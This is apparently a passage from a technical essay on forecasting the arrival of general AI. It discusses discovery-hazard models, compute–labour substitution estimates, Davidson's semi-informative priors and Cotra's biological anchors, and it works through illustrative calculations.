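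Doraszelski (2003) classes Loury's model as memoryless because a firm's current chance of discovery doesn't depend on what it learned from past research. That is hard to believe about AI, where researchers learn from failed experiments what not to try. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* instead makes the hazard of discovery depend on a firm's experience, measured as the total time it has spent on research.

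The hazard can depend on the number of experiments per year or on the total run so far. This choice hardly affects the forecast while compute grows at a steady exponential rate, because both quantities then grow at the same rate. It matters only if growth stops, since yearly experiments then stay level while the total keeps rising. In the worked example, with compute frozen at today's level, the median is 15.1 years if the hazard depends on the total and 23.1 years if it depends on yearly experiments.

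### When ideas become harder to find

Past research can also make each new experiment less likely to succeed, if people have already found what was easy to find. In the worked example, a fall in the chance of success of about 21% a year would cancel the effect of growing compute. The hazard would stay at 3% and the median at 23.1 years, even though compute more than tripled every year. If the chance of success fell by 25% a year, the hazard would shrink over time, and there would be a 59% chance that nobody ever finds the idea.

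It may be more realistic to let the difficulty depend on how much people have already tried rather than on the date. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the number of experiments this year divided by the 0.8 power of the number of experiments so far. With steady growth, this again gives a β of 0.2 and a median of 8.0 years. If compute stops growing, the result is very different.

| Why β is only 0.2 | Median with steady growth | Median if compute stops growing |
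|---|---|---|
| Accumulated experience helps, but only a little | 8.0 years | 15.1 years |
| Experiments run at the same time overlap | 8.0 years | 23.1 years |
| Past experiments have used up the easy ideas | 8.0 years | about 8,800 years |

In the last row, the chance of discovery within a century is only 19%, because at this pace of growth all past experiments together equal less than a year's work at today's level. With growing compute, researchers run ten times as many experiments as have ever been run within two years, but with frozen compute this takes most of a decade, and the next factor of ten takes most of a century. I wouldn't take 8,800 years literally, but the table shows that we can't predict the effect of a long pause from a good fit to years of steady growth.

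*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecast on a related equation. In this model, algorithms improve faster with more experiment compute and more slowly as they get better, so researchers need ever more experiments to maintain the same percentage rate of improvement. The paper forecasts the "time horizon", a measure of progress used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a person would need, that it completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

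In this model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon, because the slowdown reduces both training and experiments. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues expected AI systems to manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems had to succeed four times out of five, the delay was seven years. They checked that larger AI models from the same family have longer time horizons, roughly as their model requires, but they assumed rather than tested the effect of experiments on algorithms.

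The historical record may make that effect look stronger than it is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents experiments and extrapolations suggesting that most of the progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023 could come from switching from LSTMs to transformers and from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. Both changes save more compute at larger scales, so algorithms would have seemed to improve quickly as compute grew even if nobody had found anything new. A forecaster who estimated β from that period would mistake these growing savings for faster discovery of new ideas.

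### Whether compute can replace researchers

A constant β also involves an assumption about how well compute can substitute for researchers. If compute grows a thousandfold and the number of researchers stays the same, somebody still has to design the experiments and interpret the results. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, they are useful only in a fixed proportion, like left and right shoes.

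The usual formula combines compute K and labour L into a single amount of research effort,

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights, giving the same researchers 100 times as much compute multiplies research effort by 30 if σ is 2, by 10 if σ is 1, and by just under 2 if σ is 0.5. It does nothing if σ is zero.

With a fixed number of researchers, β stays constant only if σ is 1. If researchers and compute are complements (σ below 1), β shrinks towards zero as compute grows. If the hazard in the worked example is 3% times research effort, with equal weights and σ at 0.5, it can never exceed 6%, and the median is 12.2 years. With the same weights and σ at 1, the median is 4.6 years.

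In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the choices of four companies. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had called the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to that possibility.

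Their data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, giving 27 observations, each of one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the rental price of compute and the amount of research compute. They then compared changes in compute per employee with changes in the price of labour relative to compute. If compute per employee rises by a larger percentage than the relative price, σ is above 1.

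The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, which implies that they are strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on it.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models, and these take more compute as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments, which they defined as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make researchers and frontier experiments almost perfect complements.

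The two results also differed in how robust they were when Whitfill and Wu varied the data. The second stayed close to zero or below it in every variant. The first was between 1.5 and 2.8 in most variants, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of these tests as qualitatively similar, though 0.89 implies complements and the higher estimates imply substitutes.

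The second estimate has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied this ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, once as a control and once, divided by three, as research compute. The near-perfect fit is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence that researchers and experiments are complements. The first estimate would still hold if the ratio were wrong, as long as the true ratio didn't change over time.

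Whitfill and Wu have since co-written a paper that calls these findings inconclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that laboratories could settle the matter by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, and a cheap substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, labour and compute are complements. Another later paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves experiment compute out of its model but notes that it could be a bottleneck.

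For now, σ may not matter much to a forecast of the idea date. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. When both inputs grow at similar rates, research effort grows at a similar rate too, whatever the value of σ. That value becomes important if one input stops growing, for example if chips run short while hiring continues.

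### How much compute goes to experiments

Laboratories seem to use far more compute for experiments than for final training. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only 9.6% of that went to the final training of released models. The shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. If these figures are right, the ratio that Whitfill and Wu took from the press was the wrong way round, perhaps because its training figure included many unreleased runs.

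The remaining 77% to 90% is an upper limit on experiments' share of compute, because it also includes generating synthetic training data and training models that are never released. The figures measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments waste more computer time than final training does, through failed jobs and waiting, so their share of FLOP is probably lower than their share of spending.

More recent figures are less detailed. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If Anthropic divided its research compute as OpenAI did in 2024, at least 45% of its total compute spending went to work other than final training.

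Spending on experiments is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, up from $5 billion the year before. If chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, that spending bought 2.7 times as much compute, an increase of 0.43 orders of magnitude, which is a little below the rate in the worked example. Growth since then has probably been faster. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

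These budgets are indirect evidence about β. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget as efficiently as possible, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. If most of the rest is compute, and companies divide their budgets efficiently, 1% more compute adds something like 0.6% to research effort. Some of that effort is duplicated, but β would still probably be well above 0.2 for the kind of progress that companies pay for.

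### An idea that needs thought

The missing idea may be a kind of progress that depends little on compute. McCarthy expected the obstacle to be conceptual, and a concept might come from mathematics, from neuroscience, or from someone puzzling over why a tiny network fails at a simple task. Such small systems, called toy models, need almost no compute. Once people can run more of them than they have time to think about, extra compute adds almost nothing, so β is close to zero. Laboratory budgets aren't evidence against this, because companies mostly pay for experiments to improve methods that already work.

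The best reply is that researchers still have to find out whether an idea is right. They propose far more ideas than they can use, and many that look good in a small network fail in a large one. If researchers can come up with the candidates by thinking but need large experiments to identify the right one, compute still affects when they find it. In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson argues that the debate about self-improving AI depends partly on the same question of whether the most important advances show up in small models or need a great deal of compute to demonstrate.

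Researchers could test this on past advances by rebuilding each one at small scale and checking whether its advantage would have been clear to someone who didn't know the outcome. The transformer is a partial example, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. However, a smaller advantage might still be visible in a small experiment. A few improvements to language models may also be a poor guide to an idea that nobody has had. Small experiments are more useful if people learn to extrapolate from them. Whitfill and Wu note that a laboratory which could predict large results from experiments a thousandth of the size could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one large experiment.

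Until someone settles the question, a forecaster can divide the probability between the two possibilities. Suppose that β is equally likely to be 0.2 or zero, and that the hazard today is 3% in both cases. The median idea date is then 10.4 years away, not much later than the 8.0 years for a β of 0.2. But the date by which discovery is 90% likely is 54 years away, compared with 13 for a β of 0.2.

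## Repeated attempts, a minimum of computing, and what past failure shows

The examples so far used invented discovery hazards. One obvious piece of evidence for a real estimate is that people have been trying to build general AI since 1956 without success. How far these failures should lower the estimate depends on how high it was to begin with and on whether the early attempts could have worked at all.

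Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. Each year this person hears how much time, labour and compute has gone into AI research, and whether general AI exists yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to general AI being developed by the end of 2036. Davidson used the usual definition of general AI and added the condition that the system costs no more than a human doing the same work.

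### From Laplace's rule to a first-trial probability

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The same rule applies to an unbroken run of failures. If each calendar year counts as one attempt, or "trial", at general AI, then after 64 failures up to 2020 the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

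Davidson rejected this result because, applied in 1956, the rule would have given general AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, and rises to 99% if each trial is a month instead of a year.

His solution was to choose the first-trial probability directly. If it is 1/N, and one imaginary success remains in the record, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). The chance that at least one of the next m trials succeeds is

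m / (N + n + m − 1).

The fewer imaginary ("virtual") successes a forecaster assumes, the more each failure lowers the estimated chance of success. After 50 failures, an initial estimate of 1/100 falls to 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson considered the drop to 1/600 too large and the drop to 1/105 too small, and mostly used one virtual success.

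To choose the first-trial probability, he looked at how long comparable projects had taken. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and eventually did, taking a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so he lowered the estimate to a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. He also derived an upper limit of about 1/130 from inventions that transformed work and society, and cited a study of well-known mathematical conjectures, which found that about one in 170 open conjectures was solved each year. He considered all these arguments weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle.

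With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2% by 2036. At the ends of the range it gives 1.5% and 8.9%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability, but rightly stresses that the choice of comparable projects greatly affects the result. Unlike the Median Group's model, this one doesn't require an estimate of what share of the work researchers have already done.

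### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

A year in which ten thousand people work on AI is presumably more likely to succeed than a year in which ten do. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial: a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, and a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run so far. He used percentages because his uncertainty about the required effort spanned several orders of magnitude.

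When he based trials on researchers, he set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as with calendar years. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, so AI had been getting roughly 2.5 times the typical number of trials. The extra trials add to both past failures and future chances of success, but the added chances have the larger effect, and the forecast rises to 8%.

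He assumed that the price of compute would fall a hundredfold by 2036 and that the most expensive training run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had cost about $4.6 million. These assumptions imply that training compute would grow by three to six orders of magnitude in 16 years. He set the chance of success per trial in several ways, some using estimates from brains and evolution, and their average was 15%.

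| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The overall estimate gave equal initial weight to the three definitions and 10% to the possibility that general AI is impossible. It put the chance of general AI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Davidson's cautious and aggressive versions gave 1% and 18% by 2036. According to Epoch AI, the central forecast doesn't reach 10% until about 2044, and its median is after 2100. The forecast was cautious even within Open Philanthropy. One participant in the 2025 forum thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalled Davidson's timelines as much longer than those of the foundation's biological anchors report, which had a median about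 30 years away.

General AI had not arrived by the end of 2025. Davidson had worked out in advance that this would lower the central estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain. But compute has grown far faster than he expected. In his central case, the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2036, which together with cheaper chips implies growth of 4.3 orders of magnitude from 2020. At the fivefold yearly growth of recent years, that much growth took about six years rather than sixteen. The 4.6% estimate is therefore also out of date, because it was calculated as if most of the compute trials before 2036 were still to come.

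### Attempts that could not have succeeded

Some of the methods behind the 15% don't count the early failures. Under Davidson's "brain debugging" hypothesis, the first general AI will need at least as much computing power as a human brain, and its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to remove the bugs and check that it works. Two weeks is about 10^6 seconds, so with Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain, the minimum is 10^21 FLOP. On this hypothesis, the chance of success is zero until somebody uses that much compute to develop a system.

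If the minimum is about 10^21 FLOP, the failures of the 1960s are no evidence about how hard the idea is to find, since even the right idea would have failed on those machines. GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times the minimum. So by 2020, the attempts that could provide such evidence covered only 2.5 orders of magnitude of computing power.

To see what this does to the forecast, take the version in which general AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 10^41 FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in nervous systems over the course of evolution. That is 20 orders of magnitude above the minimum. With one virtual success, the chance of success during the next d orders of magnitude, after n orders of failure, is

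d / (20 + n + d).

With n at 2.5, compute growth of 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036 gives a probability of 13%, and growth of 6.3 gives 22%. Starting the count in 1956 with a dollar's worth of compute, and changing nothing else, adds about 15 orders of magnitude over which attempts failed and lowers the probabilities to 8% and 14%.

The exact minimum has little effect on the forecast. In Carlsmith's calculation it ranges from 10^19 to 10^23 FLOP, and moving it to either end changes the forecast from 13% to only 11% or 15%. A late start also makes little difference to someone who was pessimistic from the beginning. With calendar years and a first-trial probability of 1/1000, Davidson's forecast is 1.5% whether the count begins in 1956 or 2000, because someone who expected the search to take a thousand years learns very little from a few decades of failure.

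The late start also helps with an objection to the whole framework, that the "first trial" has no clear meaning. Critics point out that the earliest attempts at most inventions had no chance of success. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on the electric light bulb for centuries without making one, but their failure would not have shown that nineteenth-century inventors would probably fail too. On this view, no first attempt had a definite chance of success, let alone a chance that stayed the same for every later attempt.

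Davidson gave three replies. First, a forecaster can start the count later, once success has become possible. Second, a forecaster can require several achievements instead of one, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. Third, a forecaster can do without trials, because the formula can be read as a distribution over the total effort required. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then means an even chance of success within the first 299 years, and dividing each year into months changes nothing as long as the chance over some longer period stays the same. The third reply deals with the worry about definitions, but the light-bulb example illustrates a different problem, counting hopeless attempts, which only a later start fully solves.

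### What seventy years of failure are worth

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the number of failures that count. The inputs are invented for illustration, so the results are not a forecast. Suppose the hazard h is constant but unknown, and a forecaster initially gives it an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/20 a year. The distribution's density is 20e^(−20h), so low hazards are more likely than high ones.

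If the hazard is h, the chance of n years of failure is e^(−hn). Multiplying this by the initial density gives something proportional to e^(−(20+n)h), which is another exponential distribution, now with a mean of 1/(20 + n). Averaging over it, the chance of ten more years of failure is (20 + n)/(30 + n). So

P(success in the next 10 years) = 10 / (30 + n).

The chance is 10% if all 70 years since 1956 count, and 28% if only the six years since GPT-3 do. The median remaining wait is 90 years in the first case and 26 in the second, though both forecasters started with the same opinion and have seen the same history.

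| Average hazard expected at the start | No failures count | 6 failures count | 70 failures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 a year | 67% | 48% | 12% |
| 1/20 a year | 33% | 28% | 10% |
| 1/300 a year | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

After seventy failures, the two optimists make almost the same forecast, and the pessimist's forecast has hardly changed. Davidson reached a similar conclusion with his more elaborate model. Past failure is a good reason not to be confident that general AI will come soon, but it can't by itself justify a probability much below 5% that it will come by 2036. Anyone with a forecast that low must have another reason, such as having expected from the start that the search would take many centuries.

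A forecaster who doesn't know whether the early attempts counted should weight the two possibilities by how likely each makes the failures so far. If every attempt since 1956 could have succeeded, the chance of 70 failures in a row was 22%. If only the last six could have, the chance of six failures was 77%. A forecaster who began with equal weights should therefore raise the weight on the late start from 50% to 78%. The two forecasts, 10% if the early attempts counted and 28% if they didn't, then average to 24%, compared with 19% under equal weights.

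The same reasoning gives even more support to the possibility that nobody will ever find the idea, because past attempts would then have been certain to fail. If all three possibilities start with equal weight, the forecast is 12%. Past failure makes the late start more credible only when compared with the claim that success was possible, and fairly likely, all along.

Davidson's results show that past failure makes it more likely that general AI is impossible, especially if the alternative was an optimistic forecast. When he gave impossibility an initial weight of 20%, the failures up to 2020 raised it to 50% if the alternative was his most optimistic compute rule with a 1956 start, but only to 22% if the alternative had the brain-debugging start. A more optimistic starting assumption could even lower the final forecast. With calendar-year trials and the same 20% weight, a first-trial probability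 of 1/50 gave a 7.9% chance of general AI by 2036, while 1/10 gave 5.9%, because the same failures shift more weight to impossibility when success was expected sooner.

### When attempts became affordable

A laboratory that can afford only one training run above the minimum computing power can hardly search for the missing idea, because it can test only one candidate at that scale. In 2020, comparing a hundred new ideas at the scale of GPT-3 would have cost about $460 million.

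Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that this had just changed. A run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which he took to be very roughly what a human brain does in a lifetime, then cost about $200,000, and he expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years. A hundred runs would therefore cost $20 million, and later $3 million. Replying to someone who saw no reason to expect a much better approach than language models within the next decade, Greenblatt argued that if general AI is likely to come around the time people can afford many lifetime-scale experiments, along with some much larger training runs, then that time has arrived. He didn't think this argument alone justified more than about a 25% chance within ten years, but he considered it substantial when combined with the progress of language models.

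By this argument, the informative record is even shorter, because it starts when many attempts became possible rather than with the first attempt. The argument also implies that the record will soon grow quickly. If cheaper compute lets researchers make ten times as many serious attempts in the next decade as in all the years before, and they all fail, those failures will be much stronger evidence than anything in the record so far.

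The argument has two weaknesses. First, laboratories may spend the cheaper compute on improving language models rather than on testing alternatives, and then the number of attempts at a different idea would grow much more slowly than one would expect from the fall in prices. Second, a human lifetime is the right scale only if the missing idea would let a machine learn about as efficiently as a person does. If the machine would need a thousand times more compute, researchers still can't afford to test the idea a hundred times, and their failures so far remain uninformative.

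### If compute stopped growing

On Davidson's definition, a compute trial happens only when somebody trains a system with more compute than anyone has used before. If compute stayed at its present level forever, there would be no more trials, and so no chance of general AI. By contrast, the previous section's basic model depends on the level of compute, so the search would continue at a steady rate.

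Davidson would have preferred to count increases in the total compute ever used for AI research, but that is harder to measure. This total would keep growing after a freeze, though by a smaller percentage each year. He noted the same effect for researchers. If their number stays constant for long enough, a new trial comes only when the field's age increases by 1%.

The next table compares the three assumptions, using an invented hazard of 3% a year when the freeze begins, after a period of fivefold yearly growth.

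| What creates a chance of success | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new record for the largest run | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Growth in all compute used so far | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| The compute in use each year | 26% | 45% | 95% |

The zeros are hard to believe for a missing idea. People have tried only a minute fraction of the programs that existing computers could run, and they would keep thinking of new ones, which they could test as easily after the freeze as before it. The steady rate overstates the chance over a long period, because researchers would use up the easy ideas and because a forecaster who doesn't know the true hazard should lower the estimate as failures accumulate. But for the first decade or so, a slowly declining chance seems much closer to the truth than zero.

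The zeros would make sense if the necessary programs already existed and only the amount of compute they need were unknown. Each new compute record would then test one more possible value of that threshold, and a freeze on compute would end the testing. The 15% estimate is best understood as this kind of compute-anchored forecast, with a very uncertain threshold and no separate search for an idea.

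A model of both requirements must set the chance of success to zero below some minimum amount of compute. Above that minimum, the hazard (the chance of success per unit of time, given no success so far) must depend on the level of compute and on the people using it. Davidson suggested a step in this direction as future work, defining a trial as a 1% increase in a combination of labour and compute. If compute then stopped growing, trials would continue as long as the research workforce kept expanding.

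### When several achievements are missing

Davidson also considered that general AI may require several separate achievements, such as good planning, good memory and learning from few examples. This conjunctive model gives each achievement its own first-trial probability and record of failure, and multiplies the separate chances together, as the two-date model does.

If two achievements each have a first-trial probability of 1/100, each had a 39% chance of being complete by 2020 and has a 45% chance of being complete by 2036. Squaring these gives the chance that both are complete, which is 15% by 2020 and 20% by 2036. Since they were not both complete by 2020, the chance that they will be by 2036 is (20 − 15)/(100 − 15), or 5.4% using unrounded figures. The model with a single achievement gave 4.2%, and a model with a hundred gives 6.9%.

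Requiring more achievements raises the forecast because Davidson kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%. He did so because he had already allowed for the difficulty of combining several achievements when he chose 1/300. Requiring more of them makes success in the 1950s and 1960s very unlikely, so more of the 25% has to come from later decades. He also assumed only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020, and after 64 years of work it could easily have been just one.

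Knowing that several achievements are missing would change the forecast much more. With Laplace's first-trial probability of 50% for each, the chance of general AI by 2036 is 20% if one is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are.

Those low figures depend heavily on the assumption that the achievements are independent. Even if researchers had completed 997 of the 1,000, the model would treat the last three as hard because each remained unfinished after 64 years of effort, and the other 997 successes would not raise its estimate of their chances. Davidson called the assumption fairly unrealistic. In practice, the same advance often helps with several problems, and one shared obstacle, such as too little compute, could explain why all three remained unfinished.

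### One probability or several

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the report, had a more basic concern about using a single probability measure for a question this uncertain. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias would both give heads a probability of one half, although the first person knows much more about the coin. Davidson considered many sets of inputs but averaged them into one number, and Halpern thought this threw away the information about how little anyone knows. Halpern preferred to keep a set of probability measures, give each a weight, and choose the action that minimises the worst weighted regret, where regret is the loss compared with the best action one could have taken. He also suspected that ten clever people would think of relevant factors that the report had missed.

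Davidson replied that he had wanted to begin with the simplest standard analysis, and that he would have to specify the possible actions and their consequences to compare decision rules. He accepted that the report probably left out unknown factors and was only one perspective on the question.

He also worked out an example in which the choice of rule changes the decision. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if general AI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. Four out of five equally weighted measures imply that it is far away. The expected value of investing is then 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But the largest possible regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone following Halpern's rule invests.

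Halpern's objection also applies to the example with 70 years of failure. The 24% was a weighted average of a 10% forecast and a 28% forecast. Someone using his method would keep the two forecasts separate, with more weight on the 28%, until they had to make a decision.

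## Ideas that lower the computing requirement

The models so far have mostly used a fixed compute threshold. In practice, researchers keep finding cheaper ways to train AI, and each of these lowers the threshold. Write C(t) for the compute that a leading project can use at time t, and R(t) for the compute that general AI would take with the methods people know at that time. General AI arrives at the earliest t for which

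C(t) ≥ R(t).

Suppose the compute required for general AI, R, starts G orders of magnitude above the compute available, C. If C grows by c orders of magnitude a year and better methods lower R by a orders of magnitude a year, the gap closes in G / (c + a) years. In this model, an idea that cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of ten brings general AI closer by the same amount as a computer ten times bigger.

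### Smooth decline and sudden drops

The two examples in this section are illustrations with invented inputs, not forecasts. In both, general AI needs eight orders of magnitude more compute than anyone has today, and available compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year.

In the first example, many small improvements lower the requirement by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, halving it each year. The gap narrows by 0.8 orders a year, and general AI arrives after ten years.

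In the second case, each year brings a 5% chance of an idea that lowers the requirement a millionfold, and otherwise the requirement stays the same. The average decline is again 0.3 orders of magnitude a year (6 × 0.05). Without such an idea, growth in compute alone takes 16 years to close the gap. With one, growth in compute has to close only two orders of magnitude, which takes four years.

| | Smooth decline | Sudden drops |
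|---|---|---|
| Chance of general AI within 4 years | 0% | 18% |
| Chance within 10 years | 100% | 39% |
| Chance within 15 years | 100% | 53% |
| Median arrival | 10 years | 13.9 years |
| Average arrival | 10 years | 11.4 years |

Sudden drops in the computing requirement make the date much less certain. They also make it later on average, because a big idea often lowers the requirement by more than the gap that remains. If an idea worth six orders of magnitude comes in year ten, compute has already covered five of the eight orders needed, so only three of the idea's six bring general AI closer, and the other three become compute overhang.

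If compute stopped growing, general AI would still arrive. The wait would be 27 years if the computing requirement fell smoothly, and a median of 34 years if it fell in sudden drops, because two drops would then be needed.

The two-date model is the extreme case of a sudden drop. The computing requirement is infinite until someone finds the missing idea, and then it falls at once to a fixed threshold.

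Studies of past algorithms have found both steady and uneven progress. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found mostly incremental gains that formed a fairly smooth curve and were roughly 50% to 100% as large as the gains from better hardware. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) covers many more families of algorithms and reports less even progress, with 14% improving enough to transform how people could use them while others hardly improved.

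### The biological anchors report

The best-known forecast in which the computing requirement falls over time is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to predict when transformative AI would arrive. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that she used a more specific stand-in, the compute needed to train a single model that would transform the economy if people ran many copies of it.

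Her starting point was the value of R in 2020. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* defines this as the compute it would take to train such a model with the machine-learning architectures available that year. For the estimates she trusted most, Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the compute the model uses for each second of experience. Cotra started with 10^15 FLOP for the brain and multiplied it by ten because the designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated. P is the number of weights, which she put at about 3 × 10^14 by assuming the model would have the same ratio of compute to weights as existing networks. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with the number of weights.

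H, the horizon length, is roughly how much experience is needed to determine whether a change to the model's weights helped. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for learning to run a long project. The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and it explains most of the spread in her median estimates, from 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones. A one-year horizon is about 3 × 10^7 times as long as a one-second horizon, a difference of more than seven orders of magnitude.

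These figures are based on the assumption that a larger version of a 2020 network would work, given enough data and compute. Cotra assigned a 10% probability to all her anchors being too low.

Cotra then let R fall steadily, halving every two to three years, or about 0.10 to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. Her main evidence came from image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed for transformative AI, and because doing so might require progress on several problems at once.

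She also distinguished this steady progress from "breakthrough" progress, in which a task that was impossible or needed an astronomical amount of computing power becomes feasible. A missing idea is breakthrough progress, and a steady halving time doesn't describe it.

The resulting forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. In a February 2026 follow-up on the same blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander wrote that Cotra had been nearly right about spending and chip prices but had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Algorithms had become about three times as efficient every year, rather than the 1.3 times she had assumed. With compute included, the yearly improvement was 10.7-fold rather than 3.6-fold. At the faster rate, closing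 a gap of ten orders of magnitude takes less than ten years instead of 18.

### Effective compute and what it hides

The 10.7-fold figure is a growth rate of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If methods are 100 times as efficient as in 2020, a training run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods. Measured in effective compute, the requirement stays at its 2020 value, and general AI arrives when effective compute reaches that value. This is equivalent to the falling-requirement model, which treats the same efficiency gain as a reduction in the physical compute required.

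The rate at which efficiency improves, through better training data as well as better algorithms, is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If the compute gap is eight orders of magnitude and physical compute grows fivefold a year, closing it takes 8 years at the twofold rate and 3.3 years at the fiftyfold rate.

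A single efficiency factor makes sense only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) compares the extra compute that old algorithms would need to match new ones with the compute that new algorithms could save while matching old ones. The two can differ greatly. Suppose an old method and a new one perform equally well at 10^20 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute beyond that adds one point to the old method's score and two points to the new one's. At 10^24 FLOP, the new method is four points ahead. The old method would need 10^28 FLOP to catch up, or 10,000 times more, but the new method could match the old one's score with 10^22 FLOP, or 100 times less. The efficiency gain is therefore either 10,000 or 100, depending on which comparison is used.

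A missing idea causes a worse problem, because more compute may never make up for it. AlexNet sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Later networks did this equally well with a 44th of the compute, but a photograph classifier trained with 10^50 FLOP of effective compute would still only sort photographs. If existing methods can't produce general AI at any scale, a forecaster who tracks their effective compute could see steady progress every year while general AI gets no closer.

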